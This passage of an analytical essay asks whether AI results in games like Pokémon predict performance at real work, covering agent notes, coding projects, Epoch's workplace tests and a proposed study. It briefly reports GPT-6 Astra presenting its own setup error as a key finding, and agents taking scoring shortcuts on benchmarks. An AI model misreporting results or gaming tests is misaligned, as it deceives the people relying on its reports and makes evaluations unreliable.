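Five falls in five repeats are good evidence that the note caused the problem. They don't show how common such notes are, because Martin said he had played a lot of games to find this one, and he called the result anecdotal. The correction came from a review the developer had scheduled. During play, Claude fell repeatedly without questioning the note, so the example is evidence that the model and its harness together can recover from an error, but hardly any evidence that the model can detect one on its own.

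An employer may not care who schedules the review. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced dreaming as a research preview for developers who build work agents, so Anthropic evidently expects the same remedy to help in both games and work. Martin said that other evaluations had also improved, but he showed only the trapdoor case in detail.

An agent can also lose correct notes or fail to act on them. According to one viewer, Opus 4.6 wrote down what a floor switch in Victory Road looked like, which helped it with later switches until it deleted the note while tidying its files. Opus 4.7 kept its record of a switch to the left of a boulder but took nearly a day to realize it should keep pushing the boulder left.

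The best example for defenders of game benchmarks is Opus 4.5's return to the Safari Zone for the gold teeth, more than 100,000 steps after it had ignored them. Its notes still recorded where to go. Few tests of agents on work tasks require them to use information after such a long delay.

### What better notes contain

Anthropic compared the game notes of two models at 14,000 steps, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and Opus 4.6 had ten. This comparison is the best-known evidence that models have improved at keeping notes.

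The contents of the notes differ more than the numbers do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly wrote down what characters in the game had told it, such as that one caterpillar Pokémon is poisonous and another isn't. Opus 4.6 kept a file of lessons from its own failures, including that the bag holds only 20 items and that a Bellsprout must be beaten before it can put its opponent to sleep. It also noted that it had checked 20 squares of a wall and found them all solid, so it wouldn't need to test them again.

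The step counts in this comparison were only roughly equal, since the note about the wall is labeled step 14,557. Martin called the newer notes "tactical" in his article but used the same word for the older, worse notes in his talk on dreaming. These labels are impressions, and nobody seems to have scored the notes by a fixed standard.

A bigger problem is that better notes may result from better play. Opus 4.6 also sees and reasons better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a player who gets further has more worth writing down. Anthropic could test this by swapping the files, so that each model continued a saved game with the other's notes. If Opus 4.6 slowed down sharply with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31 files, that would show that the notes themselves matter a great deal.

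Tests that keep the model the same are more informative about the effect of notes, though they involve web research rather than games. Anthropic reports that a folder for notes raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on one set of difficult search questions from 60.4% to 67.2%. A longer run helps only a model that can tell which information to keep. On a related set of questions, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however far Anthropic let it continue through compaction, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84% with the same setup.

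The Earthborne Rangers results showed that keeping notes doesn't prove a model is learning. The models tested in July 2026 could make some use of a person's advice but couldn't write equally good advice in their own notes. Epoch AI wondered whether this gap would last, and the learning scores it reported in October suggest that it had begun to close.

### Notes in long coding projects

Game notes and work notes are similar enough that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* discusses them together, comparing the to-do lists of the programming agent Claude Code with the notes Claude keeps while playing Pokémon. In one game note, Claude recorded that it had trained for 1,234 steps on Route 1 and that its Pikachu had gained eight of the ten levels Claude was aiming for. After each loss of context, the agent reads its notes and continues training.

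In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Each session began with no memory of the previous ones, so Carlini told the agents to record their progress in files. When stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of failed approaches.

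Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, also at Anthropic, had Opus 4.6 spend a few days writing a program that predicts the properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent kept a similar log of failed approaches and why they failed. Mishra-Sharma warns that without such entries, later sessions "will re-attempt the same dead ends". His example of a good entry names a method for solving the equations that proved unsuitable and the method that replaced it.

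That entry serves the same purpose as the note about the solid wall. The same model listed failed approaches both in a game and at work to avoid repeating them. This directly supports the premise that agents handle long tasks the same way in both settings. The game demanded more in one respect, because Claude developed its maps and strategy notes in Pokémon without instructions on how to organize its memory, while people told the coding agents what to record.

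But the evidence is one-sided. All these accounts of long tasks come from employees of Anthropic, which sells Claude, and both projects largely succeeded. The reported failures are credible, but two projects can't show whether lost context and false beliefs are the main reasons long tasks fail. The same accounts also describe other causes. Mishra-Sharma's agent spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once, which suggests it lacked expertise. Late in Carlini's project, new features frequently broke old ones.

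NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* argues more cautiously, and only from failure, that an AI that can't handle an unfamiliar game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. Opus 4.6 fits this view poorly. It wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, then spent months stuck in Victory Road, in a game whose walkthroughs it had almost certainly read. This doesn't refute the argument, because a compiler project is much more predictable than most of the real world. But a model can evidently fail at a long game and still succeed at long work if the work is in text and comes with good tests.

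### How closely games resemble jobs

How far success in a game carries over depends on the job. The table compares a Pokémon run with the two coding projects and with the office move from the earlier example, which involves more people.

| Feature | Pokémon run | The two coding projects | Office move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Days to months | A few days to two weeks | Weeks to months |
| Feedback | Immediate at a wall, very late for a missed item | Quick wherever a test exists | Often late, such as complaints after the move |
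| Hidden information | Unexplored places | Faults that no test covers | What staff and suppliers want or plan |
| Changing goals | Main goal fixed | Main goal fixed, though a person could change the instructions | Common |
| Other people | Scripted characters | A supervisor and, for the compiler, other agents | Staff, landlords and suppliers |
| Cost of time | The game waits | Computing costs | Rent, and a fixed moving date |
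| Who defines success | The game's designers | A person, mostly through tests | The company, sometimes only afterwards |

Games match real-world work most closely in length, especially if length is measured by how often the agent has to continue from notes or a summary. At each of these handovers, the agent can lose a fact or pass on a false one. Qingze Hu's vision-only harness discarded the history every 20 steps, so a 2,000-step run had about 100 handovers. Carlini's project had nearly 2,000 handovers, spread over 16 agents working in parallel.

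Games and real work are also fairly similar in how they delay feedback. Missing the gold teeth didn't hold Opus 4.5 back until it needed the move they are traded for. In the cosmology project, Claude tested its program for a while with only one set of input values, so it had little chance of finding errors that appeared with other values.

The agent also has incomplete information in both settings, a problem that Karten and colleagues list among the open problems Pokémon poses for AI. But most of what is hidden in Pokémon stays in one place until the player arrives. In an office move, a supplier may change a delivery date without telling anyone, so a note that was correct on Monday may be wrong by Thursday. An agent that never rechecks notes that were correct when written would do badly at the office move, even though it would do well in Pokémon.

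The largest gap between games and real work is in dealing with other people. Characters in Pokémon repeat the same lines however often the player talks to them. Even copies of one model ran into problems working together that can't arise in a single-player game. When Carlini's agents began to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Running 16 agents didn't help until he redesigned the test so that they could work on different files. Pokémon battles against another player require reasoning about someone else's choices, but that player is an opponent, and most people at work need to coordinate with colleagues.

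Pokémon also doesn't penalize slowness, so a run would not expose a weakness that Carlini found in Claude. He reported that it "can't tell time" and would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. To address this, he added a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests.

### The supplied goal

Critics consider the last row of the table the most important. In a game, failures are easy to notice and the player is given a goal. At work, an agent may have to decide what a good result would be and judge whether it's getting closer. On this view, error recovery in a game is easier than it looks, because constant feedback helps the player correct misjudgments about how well things are going.

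Defenders can reply that Pokémon gives these signals rarely, whereas a programmer usually gets test results within minutes. Opus 4.5 earned eight badges in 230,000 steps, or about one every 29,000 steps. Reaching a new town also signals progress, but in a large building or a maze the model may receive no useful signal for days. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in Silph Co. and had to judge for itself whether its search was working.

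Defenders of games as tests can also point out that people supplied the goal and the signals of progress in the coding projects. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because without a nearly perfect check Claude "will solve the wrong problem". Mishra-Sharma set a target of 0.1% agreement with an established program. He writes that agents currently need a way to tell whether they are making progress if they are to do long scientific work unsupervised. If so, Pokémon resembles the long jobs that agents did in early 2026 more closely than critics acknowledge.

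However, the reply applies only to jobs for which somebody has already worked out how to measure success, and working that out can be a large part of the job. A Pokémon badge is also more trustworthy than a software test, since the player can get it only by beating the gym leader. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of the cases in most test suites, yet it still needed another compiler for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran inefficiently. He warned that people easily see tests pass and assume the job is done. Pokémon doesn't test whether a player can tell when a job is done, because the game ends by itself.

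Error recovery would be easier to compare across games and jobs if testers created the error themselves. They could save a Pokémon run, insert one false statement into the model's notes, and count the steps until the model corrects it. They could do the same with the progress file of a coding project, for instance by stating that a working method had failed. The false notes would have to be about equally easy to check, and each model would need many trials. If the models that corrected their game notes soonest also corrected their coding notes soonest, the result would give the premise that both settings use the same ability much more support than two successful projects can.

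## Whether game results track performance at real work

Planting false notes would test whether error correction carries over from games to work. Companies that cite a finished game usually imply more broadly that a model that plays well will also work well. Any of three findings could support this broader claim: models that rank high in games also rank high at work, successive models improve at both, or training a model on games makes it better at other tasks.

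A customer choosing between two models needs to know whether the one that ranks higher at games also ranks higher at real work, and there is little evidence on this. Plenty of evidence shows that successive models improve at both games and work, but it is the weakest support for the claim that game results track work performance.

### Why improving together proves little

Models have improved at both games and real work. They have progressed rapidly at Slay the Spire and have also improved on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially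 more.

Newer models benefit from more computing power, better data and better training methods, so they tend to score higher on almost any test. Game scores and performance at real work can therefore rise together across generations of models, even if game scores are a poor guide to which of several similar models works best. In the same way, children's shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age, but the relationship mostly disappears among children of the same age.

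A short calculation shows how misleading this can be. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Suppose a game test and a work test both improve at that rate but otherwise have nothing in common. Individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of two points, independently on the two tests. If the models' release dates are spread evenly over T years, the correlation between the tests is

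r = s² / (s² + 2²), where s² = 14² × T² / 12

| Period in which the models came out | Correlation between two unrelated tests |
|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.90 |
| 6 months | 0.51 |
| 2 months | 0.10 |

The correlation of 0.90 here comes entirely from the release date, so despite its size, it is not good evidence that the game measures ability at work.

Shared progress in games and freelance work is some evidence that games are a useful test. If game scores had stayed flat while agents became much better at freelance work, that would have counted heavily against games. Comparing individual releases would be more informative, because it would show whether the models that gained most in games over their predecessors also gained most at work.

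### Pokémon results compared with a general index

The index provides a way to check how well Pokémon results match general ability. The scores below come from Epoch AI's table and are rounded to one decimal place.

| Model | Index | Pokémon result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | Red, three badges |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | Red, three badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | Blue, finished in 813 hours |
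| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | Crystal, finished in 108 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | Red, stuck in Victory Road |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | Crystal, finished in about 425 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | Red, stuck in Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | Red, finished |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | FireRed, finished from screenshots alone |

Among the Claude models, those with higher index scores get further in the game. This pattern does not hold across companies. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 are 0.3 points apart, well within the uncertainty of either score, but GPT-5.1 finished Crystal in less than five days and Opus 4.5 never finished Red, which is shorter. Gemini 3 Pro has a higher index score than GPT-5.1 but took about four times as long to finish Crystal.

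The harnesses probably explain much of this, since GPT-5.1 had a minimap and Opus 4.5 didn't. Counting only finished games also exaggerates small differences. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are less than a point apart on the index, and both reached the last obstacle, but only one got past it. The table is therefore poor evidence for or against the idea that Pokémon measures something the index misses.

### Correlations with other tests

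Researchers can avoid differences in harness by testing many models the same way. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) did this with 13 models and compared their game scores with their scores on other benchmarks. It found that each game draws on a different mix of abilities, which other benchmarks often test separately.

This supports the view that games test several abilities at once, as work does. But if each game tests a different mix of them, a high score in one is weak evidence about performance in another, and even weaker evidence about performance in a job. A developer would need results from several quite different games before claiming a general ability.

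Thirteen models is also a small sample for this kind of analysis. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Comparing six games with ten other benchmarks gives 60 correlations, and about three of them would be significant by chance even if none of the abilities were related.

The link between Earthborne Rangers and general ability is easier to see, because Epoch AI plots each model's score in the game against its score on an index of general ability. A line on the chart shows the game score that the index predicts, so a model above the line plays better than its general ability implies.

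A model's distance from the chart's fitted line depends partly on Epoch's choices, such as the compaction setting and the card ban. The chart also covers models from different generations, and newer models tend to score higher on both the game and other benchmarks, which would produce some correlation by itself. Even a perfect fit would show only that results in this game track results on other benchmarks. It would not show whether those benchmarks track performance at real work, which Epoch tested on its own staff's jobs.

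### Epoch's tests on its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's regular work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. As Mantell and Stewart describe, each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would receive.

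Epoch graded the output for each task against a list of the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%.

A score of 65% doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, and someone would have had to find and fix each mistake. The models may also have earned their points on the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

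GPT-6 Astra wins nearly all its Slay the Spire runs at the easiest setting, but it failed to detect its own error in a pilot experiment. It set the limit on other models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The faulty result looked like an interesting discovery, and Astra had to suspect its own setup before it could correct the mistake.

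Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work might not have helped much.

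Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two nearly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index draws on many benchmarks, most of which aren't games, yet it didn't predict the 17-point gap. A weak link to real work is therefore not unique to games.

The small number of tasks also limits these results. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would probably be real, but its true size could be from about 2 to 32 points.

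Epoch's choice of tasks also makes it more likely that every model will fail. Before the October report, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain. "None of six models passed" is accurate for the tasks Epoch kept, but it understates how much of Epoch's work the models could do.

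### Other work tests give a different order

Nine days after Hong's report, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order of the two leaders, putting GPT-6.2 Astra first. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity. The fields were chosen because the best models could be most valuable in them. Epoch's tasks involve much more graphic design and writing for the public.

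Two tests of real work can rank models differently and both be right, because they can measure different kinds of work. Game results can't fully match both rankings, so anyone who claims that games predict real work should say which kind.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested 35 model configurations on routine office tasks such as searching files, processing spreadsheets and querying databases. The numbers and files changed each time, so memorized answers didn't help. Rankings on traditional benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones.

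Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which wants its benchmark to become the standard, so he has an interest in finding fault with existing ones. Almost all the models tested were openly available, many were small, and the only Claude model was the inexpensive 3.5 Haiku. The study is therefore weak evidence about today's leading models, but it shows that contamination and scores that poorly reflect real work are general problems of testing.

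### Strong programmers that play badly

The best-known example of a mismatch between game and job performance is Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found excellent at coding while it was circling a gym in Pokémon. One programmer described a routine in which the model wrote its plans into text files, the programmer read and lightly corrected them, and the model carried on. On the Pokémon stream, the model had to work from pictures, and nobody corrected its notes.

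A model can also do well in games but less well at real work. GPT-6 Astra did very well in games in September 2026, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed Fable 5.1 at programming. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. Two months later, Kan and colleagues still called Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, bad at software engineering, although it topped their overall ranking.

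Such cases refute a strict rule that the better player is always the better worker. They don't refute a correlation. If game and work scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of r, the chance that the better player of two random models is also the better worker is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If game results and performance at real work had a correlation of 0.7, which most researchers would consider strong, the better of two models at games would also be better at real work about 75% of the time. People would naturally talk about the other quarter of pairs. Critics who cite Opus 4.5 are relying on a single case, as are developers who cite one finished game.

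### Training a model on games

If researchers train a model on a game and it then does better at other tasks, the training must have changed something that the tasks share, which correlations alone can't show. In 2025, *LMGAME-BENCH* reported that after reinforcement learning on one of its games, a model improved at games it hadn't trained on and at planning tasks from outside the benchmark.

This is good evidence that practicing a game can teach a language model more than how to play it. By contrast, the small neural networks that learned to play Pokémon from scratch can do nothing else. A language model starts with a lot of general knowledge, and the training may teach it to apply that knowledge to planning.

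Planning tasks still differ greatly from jobs because, like games, they have clear rules and a definite goal. Some of the gain may also come from simple habits, such as giving answers in the required format or reasoning for longer before acting. Researchers could check this by training a second copy of the model for as long on something unrelated to planning, then giving both copies the same office tasks. If only the copy trained on games improved, better formatting and extra training would be unlikely explanations.

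Even if training on games greatly improved a model's performance at work, that would not be enough to make game scores a good guide to work performance. Weight training makes footballers stronger, but a club wouldn't choose its team by how much each player can lift. Game scores could also be informative without any transfer from training, just as a chess game might reveal that someone is tired even though practising chess doesn't cure tiredness. A company deciding which model to buy therefore needs evidence about whether models that rank higher at games also rank higher at work, whereas evidence of transfer matters for deciding how to train a model.

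### What makes real tasks harder

Length is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI, although defenders of games often point to how long games take. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that the length of task AI can handle varies by orders of magnitude between kinds of task. The best systems at the time scored a little over 40% on simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds, yet they could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. Models have improved greatly since, but length is still a poor guide to difficulty.

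METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, looked at other features in 2025. It scored its own test tasks on 16 factors that make work "messy", such as irreversible mistakes, scarce resources and unclear standards of success. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of similar length, although they improved at both at a similar rate. Games contain some of these features and lack others:

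| Feature | Pokémon | Slay the Spire | Earthborne Rangers | Civilization VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that the player can't undo | Almost none | Many | Some, within one game | Many |
| Scarce resources | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals that exploit weak play | No | No | No | Yes |
| Player must find out what counts as success | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cooperation with others | No | No | No | A little, through alliances |
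| Quality that needs a person's judgement | No | No | No | No |

Developers have cited Pokémon more than any other game, but it has the fewest of these features. Civilization VI has the most. A set of games could therefore cover much more of what makes work difficult than any single game does.

The last row is the hardest to fill, because nearly every game keeps score by fixed rules. In Epoch's work, the models did best at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst where the result needed judgement. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed in so much that the point got lost, while a human designer produced a simple chart. A game can't easily test for that mistake, since its rules would have to define what makes a chart clear.

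Many tests of paid work have a milder form of the same problem. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them, including the Remote Labor Index. They expected progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but found the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Game results might therefore predict scores on these tests very well but predict performance in messier jobs poorly.

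### A study that could settle the question

The decisive study would test models on both unfamiliar games and graded work. It would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores. Finding that many from a short period is possible, since Epoch AI's table lists more than 30 released between April and early August 2026.

All the models should play in the same harness. Cost and limited access to models have prevented this for full Pokémon games. In late 2025, the developers of the three main projects each had free use of only one company's models. Researchers should finalize the harness before testing and have every model play each game twice, once from screenshots and once with the true game state as text, to separate vision from planning.

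About five new games would be enough to start, provided they differ in the features METR identified. At least one should let players make mistakes they can't undo, and at least one should have rivals. The researchers would have to keep the games private until testing ended.

Each model should play each game about ten times, because noise in the scores lowers the observed correlation between game results and work performance. A test's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, the work test has a reliability of 0.8 and a single game run has a reliability of 0.4. The expected correlation from single runs would be only about 0.40. Averaging ten runs would raise the reliability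 of the game score to 0.87 and the expected correlation to 0.58.

The work should come from several professions and range from tidy to messy. Professionals should grade it without knowing which model or person produced it. They should also say whether a colleague could use it for the next step of a project, since a report can look finished and still be useless to the person continuing the work. The researchers would have to choose the tasks before testing any model and keep them all, including any that every model passes.

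A study comparing game results with work performance would also have to check the work scores for shortcuts. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of agents' attempts on 15 benchmarks. Where they could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the shortcut had raised the score by 0.45 to 1.00, on tasks where the maximum is typically 1. If models use shortcuts on the work tasks but not in the games, the study could find no correlation even if the games measure ability well.

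A group of models from the same few months would still include large and small ones, and large models tend to be better at everything. The analysis should therefore ask whether game scores (G) predict work scores (W) among models with the same general index score (E). A partial correlation estimates this:

r(GW, given E) = (r(GW) − r(GE) × r(WE)) / √((1 − r(GE)²) × (1 − r(WE)²))

If game scores and work performance each correlate at 0.9 with the index of general ability, and at 0.85 with each other, the correlation between them after controlling for the index is only 0.21. Most of the apparent link between games and work would then come from general ability, which tests that cost less to run already measure.

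Ten runs of five games by 30 models would cost roughly $110,000 at about $75 per run, the price of Qingze Hu's first FireRed run. Adding the second version of each game would double that. If two people each spent half an hour on every piece of work, with 40 pieces per model, that would take another 1,200 hours. This would be expensive for a hobbyist, but any company that advertises its models with games could afford it.

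A partial correlation well above zero would mean that game scores carry information about work performance that ordinary benchmarks miss. A value near zero could mean either that the games don't measure agentic capability or that the index already captures it, since many of its benchmarks also require agents to plan and correct mistakes. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by repeating the analysis with an index built only from short question-and-answer tests. If adding game scores improved predictions of work performance over that index but not over the full one, the games would be measuring agentic capability that other agent tests also measure.
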